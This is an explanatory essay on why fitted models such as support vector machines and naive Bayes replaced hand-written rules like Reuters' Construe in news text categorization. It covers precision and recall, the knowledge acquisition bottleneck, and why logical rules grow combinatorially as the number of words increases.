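# Why models fitted to data replaced hand-written rules as the number of input variables grew

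## What is the difference between writing a rule and fitting a model?

Text categorization means deciding which categories from a predefined list a document belongs to. A news agency does this when it marks a story as being about grain or interest rates so that subscribers can find it. A program that makes these decisions is called a classifier, and there are two main ways to build one. A person who knows the subject can write rules such as "if the story contains these words, file it here", or an algorithm can compute the classifier from documents that people have already sorted. Linear regression and logistic regression, the main models in the history below, take the second approach. They compute a number for each word and add up the numbers for the words in a document.

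Both approaches are decades old. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* (Sebastiani, 2002), a survey, traces the automatic sorting of texts into categories to the early 1960s and to Maron's work on probabilistic classification. Until the late 1980s, though, organisations that used such systems in daily business relied mostly on knowledge engineering. A specialist in expert systems (programs that imitate an expert's decisions by applying rules) worked with a subject expert to turn that person's knowledge into logical conditions. The best-known result was Construe, which Carnegie Group built for the news agency Reuters. During the 1990s this approach increasingly gave way to machine learning, above all among researchers. The advantages of learning that Sebastiani lists are accuracy close to that of human experts, a large saving of expert labour, and easy transfer to new categories.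 He treats a large vocabulary as a difficulty for learning rather than a reason to prefer it, because many algorithms could not handle all the words until someone had reduced their number.

### One decision about one story

The decision for a single category is yes or no, such as whether a story belongs to Wheat. A system with ninety categories usually has a separate classifier for each.

Human judgement is the only standard of a correct answer, and people disagree. Sebastiani gives the example of a news story about Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz musician Dizzy Gillespie, which an indexer might reasonably file under Politics, Jazz, both or neither. A classifier's error is therefore an answer that differs from a particular indexer's decision.

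Sebastiani prints a rule for the category Wheat. A story belongs there if at least one of these five lines is true of it:

- it contains *wheat* and *farm*
- it contains *wheat* and *commodity*
- it contains *bushels* and *export*
- it contains *wheat* and *tonnes*
- it contains *wheat* and *winter*, and does not contain *soft*

Each line is a clause whose conditions are joined by "and", so all of them must hold. The clauses are joined by "or", so satisfying one is enough. "Not" requires a word to be absent, but only within its own clause. A story containing *wheat*, *winter* and *soft* fails the last line, but if it also contains *tonnes*, it satisfies the line above and is classified as Wheat.

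A headline such as "Export demand lifts wheat prices" contains *wheat* and *export* but satisfies none of the five clauses, so the rule rejects a story that most editors would accept. To fix this, someone has to add a clause and then check which unwanted stories it lets in.

Sebastiani presents the rule as an example of the kind people wrote for Construe. But he took it from Apte and colleagues' *Automated Learning of Decision Rules for Text Categorization* (1994), which studies rules that an algorithm derives from stories already sorted into categories. Apte and colleagues deliberately kept the same form as human-engineered rules, so nobody could tell from the five lines alone whether a person or a program wrote them.

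### A rule and a sum for the same category

Dumais, Platt and colleagues, in *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998), put two classifiers for the Reuters category Interest (stories about interest rates) side by side. They made both up to illustrate the forms that a classifier can take. One is an if-then rule: if a story contains both *interest* and *rate*, or contains *quarterly*, then the confidence that it belongs to Interest is 0.9. The other is a sum:

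confidence = 0.3 × *interest* + 0.4 × *rate* + 0.7 × *quarterly*

Here each word stands for 1 if it appears in the story and 0 if it does not. The three numbers are weights. A classifier that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold is a linear model.

The one-sentence story "The central bank raised its main interest rate by a quarter point on Tuesday" contains *interest* and *rate* but not *quarterly*, since *quarter* is a different word. The rule's first clause holds, so the rule outputs 0.9. The sum is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. With only three words, there are eight possible cases, and the table covers them all.

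| Words in the story | If-then rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | no | 0 |
| *interest* | no | 0.3 |
| *rate* | no | 0.4 |
| *quarterly* | yes | 0.7 |
| *interest*, *rate* | yes | 0.7 |
| *interest*, *quarterly* | yes | 1.0 |
| *rate*, *quarterly* | yes | 1.1 |
| all three | yes | 1.4 |

If the threshold is 0.7, the two classifiers agree on every possible story. If too many wrong stories are getting in, someone can raise the threshold on the sum to 1.0, so that a story needs *quarterly* plus one of the other words. The rule has nothing comparable to adjust, so its owner must rewrite it. Dumais and colleagues mean this when they complain that rule-based systems make rigid yes-or-no decisions.

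The agreement in the table is partly luck. Cohen and Singer, in *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization* (1999), note that in a linear model a word has the same influence whatever other words surround it, an assumption they call "obviously unrealistic". The Wheat rule violates this assumption. It accepts a story containing only *wheat* and *farm* from its list, and one containing only *bushels* and *export*, but rejects a story with only *wheat* and *bushels*, and one with only *farm* and *export*. If four weights could reproduce this, the two accepted stories would each reach the threshold, so the four weights would add up to at least twice the threshold. The two rejected stories would each fall short of it, so the same four weights would add up to less than twice the threshold. This is a contradiction, so no set of weights on single words can reproduce the rule. A linear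 model can still represent the rule if someone adds inputs for combinations, such as "*bushels* and *export* both occur", but a person or a program then has to find the useful combinations.

Nobody computed the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 from data, but Dumais and colleagues did compute weights for their experiments. They used a linear support vector machine, which picks the weights that separate members of a category from non-members by the widest margin. The weights for Interest included *prime* at 0.70, *rate* at 0.67, *interest* at 0.63 and *discount* at 0.46. Words that count against membership had negative weights, such as *world* at −0.35 and *dlrs*, the Reuters abbreviation for dollars, at −0.71. The weight for *dlrs* is probably negative because company earnings reports, the most common stories in the collection, are full of dollar amounts. An expert writing rules about interest rates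 might well not think to count *dlrs* against membership.

### Why a news collection has about 10,000 input variables

An input variable, or feature, is one measured property of a case. Text usually has one variable per word, and its value is either whether the word occurs in the document or how often. This representation is called a bag of words, and it leaves out word order.

The number of input variables depends on the size of the vocabulary. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), Joachims took 9,603 Reuters stories and dropped words like "and" and "or", along with any word that occurred fewer than three times. That left 9,962 distinct terms, each of them an input variable. The same procedure left 15,561 terms from 10,000 medical abstracts. The Reuters stories average about 200 words, so a story of average length has non-zero values for at most about 2 per cent of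 the variables.

Losing word order causes errors. "A director with an interest in the firm said its growth rate had slowed" contains *interest* and *rate*, and both toy classifiers above treat it exactly like the central bank story. Dumais and colleagues tried to fix this by adding phrases such as "interest rate" as variables. The phrases did not improve accuracy, and the linear model's result over all 118 categories fell by 0.2 per cent. Sebastiani reports similarly disappointing results from several other experiments, though he thinks it is still an open question whether phrases can help.

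### Labelled examples and the scoring of classifiers

A labelled example is a document together with the category decisions people made about it. Staff of Reuters and Carnegie Group sorted 21,578 Reuters articles from 1987 into financial categories, according to *Using WordNet to Complement Training Information in Text Categorization*. The collection became the field's standard test material. Fitting, or training, means computing weights or learned rules from such examples.

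Researchers divide the examples into a training set and a test set before they build a classifier. Dumais and colleagues computed their classifiers from 9,603 stories, then compared the classifiers' decisions with the indexers' on 3,299 later stories. Test documents must play no part in building the classifier. Otherwise, Sebastiani says, the results are likely to be unrealistically good, because an algorithm can adapt to chance features of the documents it was given. The same caution applies to a person who writes rules after reading the test stories.

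Suppose a test set holds 1,000 stories and the indexers put 40 of them under Interest. A classifier puts 50 stories there, including 30 of the indexers' 40.

- Recall is the share of true members that the classifier found: 30 of 40, or 75 per cent.
- Precision is the share of filed stories that belong: 30 of 50, or 60 per cent.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure here because this classifier gets 970 of the 1,000 stories right, while one that files nothing gets 960 right.

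Raising a threshold normally increases precision and lowers recall. If 40 stories belong in a category and a stricter threshold leads the classifier to file 40, 28 of them correctly, then precision and recall are both 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent. This shared value is the breakeven point, which occurs when the number of stories filed equals the number that belong. Whether to favour precision or recall depends on the use. Dumais and colleagues remark that a precision of 92 per cent would please someone looking for information but might not be enough for a program that deletes e-mail.

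Breakeven, the value at which precision and recall are equal, is convenient because it reduces the two to one number, and most of the published comparisons use it. It suits a weighted sum better than a set of if-then rules, which often has no threshold to vary and so yields only one pair of precision and recall values. Sebastiani reports that Lewis, who had proposed the measure, objected that precision and recall may not be equal at any setting, in which case researchers report the average of the closest pair, an artificial figure.

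Scores over many categories need averaging too. Microaveraging pools the counts from all categories and computes one score, so common categories dominate. Macroaveraging computes a score for each category and averages those, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The choice matters for Reuters, where the earnings category has 3,964 documents and castor oil has one.

### Three contrasts hidden in "rules versus models"

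People who compare rules with models are usually comparing several things at once, and the cases above show that these can vary separately.

An expert who writes a classification rule has to describe the category in words. When an algorithm learns the classifier from examples instead, the expert only has to recognise members of the category, which Sebastiani considers easier even when no sorted documents exist at the start.

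They also differ in form, which is either logical (clauses that hold or fail) or weighted (amounts that add up), and either form can come from a person or from data. Cohen and Singer used RIPPER, an algorithm that derives if-then rules from labelled examples. From the titles of Associated Press stories, it produced a rule for the category "ireland" that accepts any title that contains *ireland*, contains both *ira* and *killed*, contains both *ira* and *shot*, or satisfies one of the other similar clauses. A person can also write weights, as Dumais and colleagues did for their illustration.

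Then there is the number of input variables.

| Classifier | Origin | Form | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rule for Interest | written, as an illustration | logical | 3 |
| Sum for Interest | written, as an illustration | weighted | 3 |
| RIPPER's rule for "ireland" | learned | logical | a small set |
| Dumais and colleagues' linear model for Interest | learned | weighted | 300 |

"Number of variables" can mean the number available to a classifier or the number it uses, and a classifier can have thousands available while using very few. RIPPER considers every word in the training documents as a possible condition and keeps a few. Dumais and colleagues started from the whole vocabulary and kept the 300 words most informative about each category. Joachims gave his support vector machines all 9,962 words.

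Construe's rules were written by hand, while a fitted linear model learns weights from data, so the two differ in both origin and form. They probably also use different numbers of words. A difference in their scores therefore cannot by itself show the effect of having many variables. Measuring that effect requires narrower comparisons, such as learned rules against learned weights on the same stories.

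## What did it take to sort news stories with hand-written rules?

Carnegie Group, which built Construe for Reuters, also tried its method in a smaller pilot. *A News Story Categorization System* (Hayes, Knecht and Cellio, 1988) describes how the pilot's rules worked, how long they took to write and which stories they got wrong. The team had an archive of many thousands of stories that people had already sorted into 72 categories, but its budget covered rules for only six: acquisitions and mergers, metals, shipping, bonds, war, and disorders such as riots.

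The incoming stories covered everything a newspaper prints. The rules for war therefore had to separate war stories from reports of crime, disasters, diplomacy and sport, and the rules for metals had to reject stories about Olympic gold medals.

### From patterns to a score

The smallest unit was a pattern, an expression that matches one or more words or phrases. Its writer labelled each pattern "probable" or "possible", depending on how strongly a match pointed to the subject. Three examples:

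- *titanium* (probable)
- *war* or *wars*, unless the word before it is *ratings* (possible)
- any form of *sell*, followed by *company*, *business* or *unit* with at most six words in between (possible)

The last pattern exists because reporters rarely write "sell the business". They write "sell the ailing Seven-Up unit" or "sell 51 pct of the common stock of its unit". The pattern as printed would miss the second phrase, which has eight words between *sell* and *unit*. A wider gap would catch it but would also match more accidental pairs. Decisions like this depend on word order, which a bag of words discards, and somebody had to make them one pattern at a time.

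A pattern set gathered the patterns for one concept, such as conflict or metals. The program counted the matches in a story and computed

score = 2 × probable matches + possible matches

If the conflict set scored 4 or more, the program proposed both war and disorders. If the metals set scored more than 2, it proposed metals. Hayes and colleagues called this pass hypothesization, and it ran the same patterns on every story. A further pass, confirmation, ran extra patterns chosen for the proposed topics to check whether the vocabulary had been misleading.

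A report from Wimbledon shows why the program needed to confirm the topics it proposed. Ivan Lendl had "emerged victorious from a pitched battle" with Tim Mayotte, and the story also described a "titanic struggle" and a "clash" on centre court. The story's conflict score reached the threshold, which takes only two probable matches, or one probable and two possible. The program proposed the topics war and disorders, but withdrew both in the confirmation pass because it found the word *tennis*.

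The team could not reject the topics war and disorders whenever a story seemed to be about sport. One story reported that South Korean police wanted to detain 160 radicals to prevent sabotage at the Asian Games, and phrases such as "violent protests" were strong enough evidence to keep disorders. The team also had to distinguish war from disorders. A match on *Iran* and *Iraq* confirmed war and removed disorders, while a story about a prison riot in Seoul mentioned no known war, so it was assigned disorders but not war. These were the most complicated conditions in the pilot, and the team wrote them as a Lisp program so that each topic could have its own order of checks.

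### Weights without fitting

The conflict score is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, like the sum for Interest that Dumais and colleagues made up, and people chose the numbers in both. The pilot team gave every pattern a weight of 2 or 1 and found no significant advantage in the finer weighting schemes they tried. They set the thresholds by trying values and watching the results, which is a kind of fitting by eye. No pattern could lower a score, whereas the support vector machine for Interest gave *dlrs* a weight of −0.71. The team instead handled evidence against a topic with exclusions inside patterns and yes-or-no conditions in the confirmation pass.

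People were setting rule weights by hand before the pilot. In *RUBRIC*, McCune, Tong and colleagues (1985) built a document search program whose users gave each rule a weight between 0 and 1, which the team stressed was "not a statistical quantity". Where several rules supported the same topic, the program kept the largest value instead of adding them up. The team tested a weighted query for violent acts of terrorism on thirty Reuters stories. With a low enough threshold, it found every relevant story and one irrelevant one, about a failed attempt to dispose of a bomb. With all the weights set to 1, a version that required both an actor and a terrorist event missed five relevant stories, and a version that accepted either let in seven irrelevant ones. The test was tiny, and the team had rated the stories before writing the query, but the results suggest that weights helped even when people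 guessed them.

### Six person-months and 500 unseen stories

Writing the pilot's rules took about six person-months. The developers read stories, wrote patterns by intuition, ran the program, and changed the rules to fix its mistakes while trying not to cause new ones. Hayes and colleagues call the work time-consuming and sometimes tedious, but say that accuracy converged.

They then ran the program on 500 stories that it had never processed and that no rule was based on. Each story took about 15 seconds. The table compares the program's decisions with those of the indexers who had sorted the archive, before and after an adjustment. The last column gives the indexers' recall after the adjustment.

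| Category | Raw recall | Raw precision | Adjusted recall | Adjusted precision | Indexers' adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 85% | 82% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Bonds | 91% | 89% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Disorders | 90% | 58% | 93% | 84% | 81% |
| Metals | 80% | 70% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Shipping | 72% | 49% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| War | 88% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 84% | 72% | 93% | 93% | 94% |

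Hayes and colleagues reported the adjusted averages, 93 per cent for both measures, in their summary of the results. They argued that the raw figures were misleading because the indexers were inconsistent and some categories were vague. To correct for this, they asked a Carnegie Group employee who had not worked on the system to review each disagreement between the program and the indexers. She saw the story and the disputed topic, but not whether the program or the indexers had chosen it. She judged each topic appropriate, inappropriate or debatable, and debatable cases counted in the program's favour.

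This procedure could only raise the program's scores, because each disagreement either stayed an error or became a success, and nobody looked for mistakes that the program and the indexers had both made. The effect was largest for shipping, where precision rose from 49 to 92 per cent. The employee must therefore have found 43 per cent of the program's shipping assignments appropriate or at least debatable, although the indexers had not made them. Hayes and colleagues do not say how many cases were debatable, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from counting debatable assignments as correct. The raw and adjusted figures are best read as the two ends of a range.

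The shipping category also shows a limit of rules based only on what a story says. Indexers filed stories there because shippers would want to read them, including stories about rough weather on the St. Lawrence Seaway (but not on the Rhine) and the devaluation of the rupee (but not of the Turkish lira). A rule writer would have to learn these preferences from an indexer, but a fitted model could in principle give *rupee* a positive weight without anyone knowing the reason, if the labelled examples contained enough such stories.

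The indexers' average recall was 94 per cent, almost the same as the program's, and their precision was 100 per cent in every category. Their errors came mostly from forgetting a category or applying a vague one inconsistently, while the program's came from misreading language, sometimes with results no person would produce.

### The 28 clear errors

Hayes and colleagues found that the program had clearly given the wrong categories to 28 of 500 stories. They called these stories "lemons" and traced the errors to six causes, but did not say how many stories each cause accounted for.

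Some errors came from rules that lacked a useful phrase or had too strict a confirmation check. Others came from short stories that used the topic's vocabulary only once or twice. Lower thresholds for short stories solved this for metals, whose vocabulary is distinctive, but Hayes and colleagues did not expect them to work for acquisitions, where the words that signal the topic are as common as *buy* and *sell*. Other errors came from stories where the vocabulary appeared too late in the text.

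The remaining causes are harder to fix. The program filed a story about the Pope's visit to Colombia under metals because the background information mentioned emerald mines. Metaphors such as "ready to go to war" and "heavy losses" misled it in a story about car industry wage talks. A report that the Chinese army would introduce non-commissioned officers used *army* four times in its ordinary sense, but was not about a war or a disorder. Adding patterns or weighting single words would not obviously help here, because the same words appear in real war stories.

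### Why people chose the words

The team considered using a statistical method to choose the words and phrases, but decided against it mainly because they believed people would choose words that drew finer distinctions. They admitted they had no direct evidence that a statistical method would have worked less well. They also said that it would take too much computation to vary the length of phrases as freely as people do, and that a statistical method would struggle with restrictions on context, such as counting a word only when none of four particular words comes after it. They considered rules as complex as those for war and disorders "essentially impossible to establish by statistical means".

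The worry about phrases mattered little, because fitted classifiers did about as well with single words as with phrases. Sebastiani cites Lewis's explanation that phrases are more numerous than words, many of them mean nearly the same thing, and each occurs in fewer documents, so an algorithm has less evidence about each one. The objection about context held up less well. Within a few years RIPPER was learning conditions such as *ira* together with *killed*, and Sebastiani names two learning methods, FOIL and Sleeping Experts, that take account of how words combine. Reproducing the whole set of checks for war and disorders is harder, and these examples do not settle whether an algorithm could do it.

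An early test of the belief about finer distinctions had mixed results. In *Joining Statistics with NLP for Text Categorization* (1992), Jacobs compared hand-written patterns with statistical word weights at General Electric's research laboratory. He computed the weights from 11,500 labelled stories and tested both methods on 700 stories from one day's news.

| Task | Method | Recall | Precision |
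|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, such as mergers | hand-written patterns | 94% | 61% |
| Topics, such as mergers | statistical weights | 73% | 79% |
| Industries, such as beverages | hand-written patterns | 34% | 18% |
| Industries, such as beverages | statistical weights | 64% | 50% |

On topics, the patterns selected more of the right stories but also more wrong ones, so they were not better at fine distinctions in this test. On industries, they did far worse on both measures. Jacobs attributed the difference to vocabulary. Stories about a topic such as bankruptcy or lawsuits use a few key expressions, no more than 20 or 30 per topic, while stories about an industry can signal it with any number of words, including the names of customers, products and devices.

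He also found the kind of mistake Hayes and colleagues had feared. In the labelled stories, *brewing* was one of the best indicators of the beverage industry, correct in 9 of 14 cases. The statistical method then filed a political story under beverages because the story described a savings and loan crisis that "was brewing".

### Construe at Reuters

Reuters used Construe in its Topic Identification System (TIS). It first applied TIS to Country Reports, an online service that indexed stories by country and type of news, where the system replaced human indexers at much lower cost.

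The published results were good. Sebastiani cites a breakeven of 0.90 that Hayes and others reported in 1990 on a subset of Reuters stories, and notes that the best classifiers of the late 1990s scored lower. Wasson, in *Large-scale Controlled Vocabulary Indexing for Named Entities* (2000), reports 94 per cent recall and 84 per cent precision for a Carnegie Group system at Reuters. The midpoint of those two figures is 89 per cent, close to 0.90, so Sebastiani and Wasson may be describing the same result.

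Sebastiani warns against reading much into the comparison. Nobody had tested another classifier on the same stories, and it is unclear whether those stories were a random subset or one favourable to Construe. Construe's score of 0.90 could be higher than another classifier's because its stories were easier or because its rules were better.

Researchers also later fitted models to data that came out of Construe. The field's standard test collection, now called Reuters-21578, dates from the system's development, according to *Test Collections*, a web page for researchers. The copy of the collection's documentation at the University of California, Irvine, lists Hayes, Knecht and Cellio among the people who did the indexing.

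### How rules helped to label RCV1

The rules played a more direct part in coding a much larger collection, Reuters Corpus Volume 1 (RCV1), which holds just over 800,000 English-language stories from August 1996 to August 1997. In *RCV1*, Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) reconstructed how the stories got their codes for topic, industry and region. TIS coded each story first. If it did not assign at least one topic and one region, an editor coded the story by hand. All stories then went to a queue, which editors reviewed every six hours. Reuters left a few codes, such as obituaries and human interest, to people because it thought assigning them was beyond the technology.

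*The Reuters Corpus Volume 1*, written by Rose, Stevenson and Whitehead of Reuters in 2002, reports that editors changed the TIS coding of 624,022 out of 806,804 stories, or 77 per cent. When a person had coded a story, a colleague changed the coding about 5 per cent of the time.

This figure looks much worse than 94 per cent recall partly because a story counted as corrected if even one of its codes was changed. One example in Lewis and colleagues' paper has seven codes. If a program gets each of seven codes right nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent, more than half of such stories will need a correction. Editors could also see which stories a colleague had already coded, which may have made them less inclined to make changes.

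The remaining 23 per cent of stories have the codes TIS assigned, which an editor had the chance to object to. A model fitted to RCV1 therefore learns partly from the output of hand-written rules. If an editor let a doubtful code stand, the model learns to repeat it, and a test on the same collection counts that as correct.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Specialists in expert systems already called the main drawback of this approach the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that someone has to put an expert's knowledge into a program by hand. Sebastiani points out that if the categories change, the knowledge engineer and the subject expert both have to come back, and if the organisation moves to a different subject, it needs a different expert and has to start from scratch. With a learning algorithm, the same program builds the new classifier, although somebody still has to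 supply documents labelled with the new categories.

The pilot took six person-months for six categories, or one person-month each. At that rate, all 72 categories would have taken six person-years. This is a rough guess, since later categories could have reused pattern sets but would also have needed more checks to tell them apart.

According to Rose and colleagues, writing TIS rules took specialised knowledge, which made it hard for Reuters to add codes or adapt to new kinds of story after the original rules were finished. The pilot had computed scores internally, but TIS gave editors no measure of confidence to rank stories by, so they could not concentrate on the doubtful ones. Reuters later replaced TIS with classifiers learned from labelled stories, which refer a story to an editor when confidence is low.

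The amount of work needed to write rules varied between systems. Wasson's employer, the database publisher LEXIS-NEXIS, had its own system of hand-built topic definitions with weights and thresholds. Each definition took about a day of staff time and worked for only one of the roughly 700 publications in the archive. This was far too slow when LEXIS-NEXIS wanted to index news by the names of tens of thousands of companies. Learning from examples was not feasible either, because many companies had too few. In a check of 40,000 companies, half appeared in at most one news story over two years.

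But company names follow regular patterns, so a program could write most of the definitions. It produced "Samson Computing", "Samson" and possible acronyms from "Samson Computing Supply Inc.", with a weight for each. Staff adjusted 17 per cent of the first 15,000 definitions by hand, and the average time per company fell below five minutes. On more than 13,500 test documents, recall was 92 per cent and precision 96.5 per cent. Wasson doubted that labelling enough documents to train a model would have taken much less time per company, even if the documents had been available.

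## Why do logical rules multiply as variables are added?

LEXIS-NEXIS could index most companies with a few variants of each company's name, because the name alone is nearly enough to tell whether a story is about the company. The Carnegie Group team had far more trouble with war, because no single word is enough to tell whether a story is about a war. When the evidence is spread across many words, a rule has to account for combinations of them, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of words.

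### Counting inputs, functions and word pairs

If each word is a yes-or-no variable that records whether the word occurs in a story, then n words allow 2^n different inputs, because each added word doubles the number. Five words give 32 inputs and twenty give 1,048,576. For the 9,962 terms that Joachims kept from the Reuters stories, the number of inputs has about 3,000 digits.

A category assigns a yes or a no to each possible input. Five words, each present or absent, give 32 inputs and therefore 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible categories. For n words there are 2^(2^n). An if-then rule can express any of these categories with one clause for each input that belongs, requiring the words that occur and forbidding the rest. In the worst case, such a rule is about as long as the list of all 2^n inputs.

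The number of possible functions is a poor guide to real rules because it includes functions no editor would want, such as "an odd number of these words occur". A weighted sum also cannot represent most of the functions counted.

The number of possible conditions matters more to someone writing a rule. Ten thousand words can form 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. A person who spent one second on each pair would need nearly seven years of eight-hour working days.

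Experts consider only the pairs of words that seem likely to be informative, and learning algorithms usually build a clause one condition at a time. In *Generalizing conjunctive and disjunctive rule learning to learning m-of-n concepts*, Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh describe an algorithm called Lord that builds a clause for each training example. The clause starts with no conditions, and Lord keeps adding whichever condition satisfied by the example improves the clause's score the most. This kind of search avoids going through all the pairs, but it can miss two words that are informative only together.

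The number of pairs therefore measures how large the search could be, but how long the finished rule must be depends on the category.

### At least k of n signs

Suppose a category has n words that each weakly suggest it, and a story belongs to the category if it contains at least k of them. For stories about interest rates, the words might be *prime*, *rate*, *interest*, *discount* and *lending*, with k = 3. Any one of these can appear in a story about something else, such as a shop's discount or a person's interest in chess, but three together would be fairly strong evidence.

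A rule made of clauses has to list all ten combinations, such as *prime*, *rate* and *interest*, or *prime*, *rate* and *discount*. The number of ways to choose k things from n is written C(n,k) and equals n! / (k! × (n − k)!), where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. A weighted sum instead gives every sign a weight of 1 and sets the threshold at k.

| Signs required | Clauses | Conditions in all the clauses | Weights plus threshold |
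|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| 3 of 100 | 161,700 | 485,100 | 101 |
| 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 1,847,560 | 21 |
| 50 of 100 | about 10^29 | about 5 × 10^30 | 101 |

A rule that requires any 10 of 20 signs needs one clause for each combination, which would take about 385 eight-hour days to write at one minute per clause. A rule that requires any 3 of 100 signs is probably closer to what happens in news, since a 200-word story contains only a few of the signs of any category. If the rule still requires 3 signs, doubling the number of possible signs from 100 to 200 multiplies the clauses by about eight. If it always requires half of the possible signs, the number of clauses nearly doubles with each added sign.

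A cleverer list of clauses cannot be shorter, even if it uses "not". The proof takes four steps.

1. Take a story that contains exactly k signs. It belongs to the category, so at least one clause must hold for it. That clause cannot require a sign that the story lacks, or forbid one that it has.
2. Suppose the clause does not require all k of the story's signs. Delete from the story a sign that the clause leaves out. Every sign that the clause requires is still there, and every sign that it forbids is still missing, so the clause still holds. The rule now accepts a story with only k − 1 signs, which is a mistake.
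3. The clause must therefore require all k of the story's signs.
4. Any other combination of k signs lacks at least one of these, so the same clause cannot accept it. Each combination needs its own clause, and there are C(n,k) combinations.

In the interest rate example, the writer cannot merge the clause requiring *prime*, *rate* and *interest* with the one requiring *prime*, *rate* and *discount* by dropping the third word. The merged clause would require only *prime* and *rate*, so it would accept a story containing just those two signs.

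A rule writer could also use groups of words joined by "or" and require every group to be satisfied. "At least 2 of 20" then means that every group of 19 words must contain at least one that occurs in the story. This takes 20 groups, compared with 190 clauses in the ordinary form. But "10 of 20" still takes 167,960 groups, so this form helps only when k is close to one end of the range.

### Joachims's word bands

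The k-of-n case is an invented category in which every sign is equally useful. It is relevant to news only if the evidence for real categories is spread over many words, which Joachims tested in an experiment.

He took the Reuters category for corporate acquisitions and ranked all 9,962 words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word occurs in a story reduces uncertainty about whether the story belongs to the category. He then split the ranking into six bands (words 1–200, 201–500, 501–1,000, 1,001–2,000, 2,001–4,000 and 4,001–9,962) and trained a separate naive Bayes classifier on each. A naive Bayes classifier estimates from labelled examples how strongly each word indicates the category, then combines the estimates as if the words occurred independently of one another.

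Even a classifier that used only the lowest-ranked words did much better than random guessing. Joachims thought it unlikely that all these words were redundant, so he conjectured that a good classifier should combine many words, and warned that discarding most of them could lose information.

Joachims's experiment shows that low-ranked words carry evidence, but it is weaker evidence that a rule writer would lose accuracy by stopping at the top 200 words. The lowest band had 5,962 words, so each could have contributed very little. Joachims trained on each band alone and did not report whether adding the lowest band to the top 200 words improved the result. His other results are mixed on this point. Of the four older learning methods he compared with support vector machines, naive Bayes scored highest with all the words, but the other three did best with the top 1,000.

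He also tested only one category this way, acquisitions, which may favour his conclusion because common words such as *buy* and *sell* signal it, so a classifier has to collect evidence from many places. Jacobs found that stories signal bankruptcy with a few key expressions, and the k-of-n argument probably applies much less well to topics of that kind.

### Exceptions and synonyms

Exceptions also make rules for real categories grow, regardless of the number of signs. Suppose an editor finds that the Wheat rule lets in recipes and wants to reject any story containing *recipe*. The rule has five clauses joined by "or", so the editor has to add "not *recipe*" to all five, because a recipe can get in through any clause without the exception.

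Exceptions that depend on two words are worse because they multiply the clauses. Suppose a story may contain either *flour* or *oven*, but a story with both is a recipe and should be excluded. A clause in a flat list can require or forbid single words, but it cannot forbid a pair while allowing each word alone. The editor must therefore split every clause into two versions, one that forbids *flour* and one that forbids *oven*, which turns five clauses into ten. Each further exception with two new words doubles the number again, so six exceptions produce 320 clauses.

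Synonyms multiply clauses in the same way. An acquisition story might have a word for buying (*buy*, *acquire*, *purchase*, *takeover*), a word for the thing bought (*company*, *unit*, *business*, *subsidiary*) and a word for the deal (*offer*, *bid*, *agreement*, *terms*). A rule that requires one word from each group needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 clauses if each combination is written as a separate clause. With ten words in each group, it needs 1,000.

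People asked to name the same thing often choose different words, so an expert who lists the words in each group from memory will probably miss some that reporters use. Each missing word removes every combination that includes it. If the expert lists three of the four words in each group, the rule has 27 of the 64 clauses it needs.

### Overlapping evidence

Overlapping clauses do no harm in a purely logical rule, because satisfying three clauses counts the same as satisfying one. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, point out that a strictly logical rule doesn't need revising when another is added, unless the two contradict each other. For example, adding more geometry rules to a program does not make the rule that parallel lines do not intersect any less true.

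This convenience disappears when rules carry degrees of confidence. The medical expert system MYCIN gave each rule a number between −1 and 1 for how much a piece of evidence raised or lowered belief in a conclusion. The scheme works only if that number is right regardless of what other evidence the program has, and Heckerman and Horvitz use a simple example to show why it often is not.

A person draws balls from one of two urns without seeing inside or putting the balls back. One urn contains one white ball and two black balls, and the other contains two white and one black. If the first ball is black, a second black ball proves that this is the urn with two black balls. If the first ball is white, drawing a black ball next raises the probability of that urn only from one third to one half. The strength of a black second ball as evidence therefore depends on the first draw.

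A fixed number is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. News stories clearly break this condition, because among stories about interest rates, knowing that *interest* occurs gives a clue to whether *rate* occurs. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that expert systems rarely meet the condition, especially when there are more than two competing conclusions.

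They also discuss a burglar alarm that an earthquake can set off. The alarm is evidence of a burglary, but weaker evidence once the owner hears a radio report of an earthquake. Similarly, the word *battle* in the Wimbledon story suggests a war until the reader comes to *tennis*.

If the strength of each piece of evidence can depend on which others are present, the number of strengths multiplies as the number of clauses did. With ten pieces of evidence, each could need a different strength for each of the 512 combinations of the other nine, for a total of 5,120. No expert would supply that many, so the practical choice is to assume the pieces are independent or to adjust the strengths of old rules when adding new ones. Setting the weights of a sum by hand raises the same problem. If *interest* and *rate* usually occur together, giving each the weight it would get alone counts much of the evidence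 twice.

### Naming intermediate concepts

The proof that "at least k of n" needs C(n,k) clauses holds only for flat lists, in which every condition refers directly to a word. Rule writers can instead define a concept once and use its name in other rules, as the Carnegie Group team did with its pattern sets. In the acquisitions example, three named groups of four words each, plus one rule that refers to the groups, replace the 64 clauses.

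Named concepts also solve the k-of-n problem. Beck and colleagues give a way to build the count step by step. There are only two ways for at least k of the first n signs to occur:

- at least k of the first n − 1 signs already occur, or
- at least k − 1 of the first n − 1 signs occur, and so does sign n.

The rule "2 of 3" for signs a, b and c can be written as "a and b, or c and either a or b", which uses five conditions instead of the flat list's six. The saving grows with more signs because larger counts can reuse smaller ones. "At least 50 of 100" needs at most 50 × 100 = 5,000 named counts, each defined by two short clauses. That is at most 10,000 clauses, compared with about 10^29 in the flat list.

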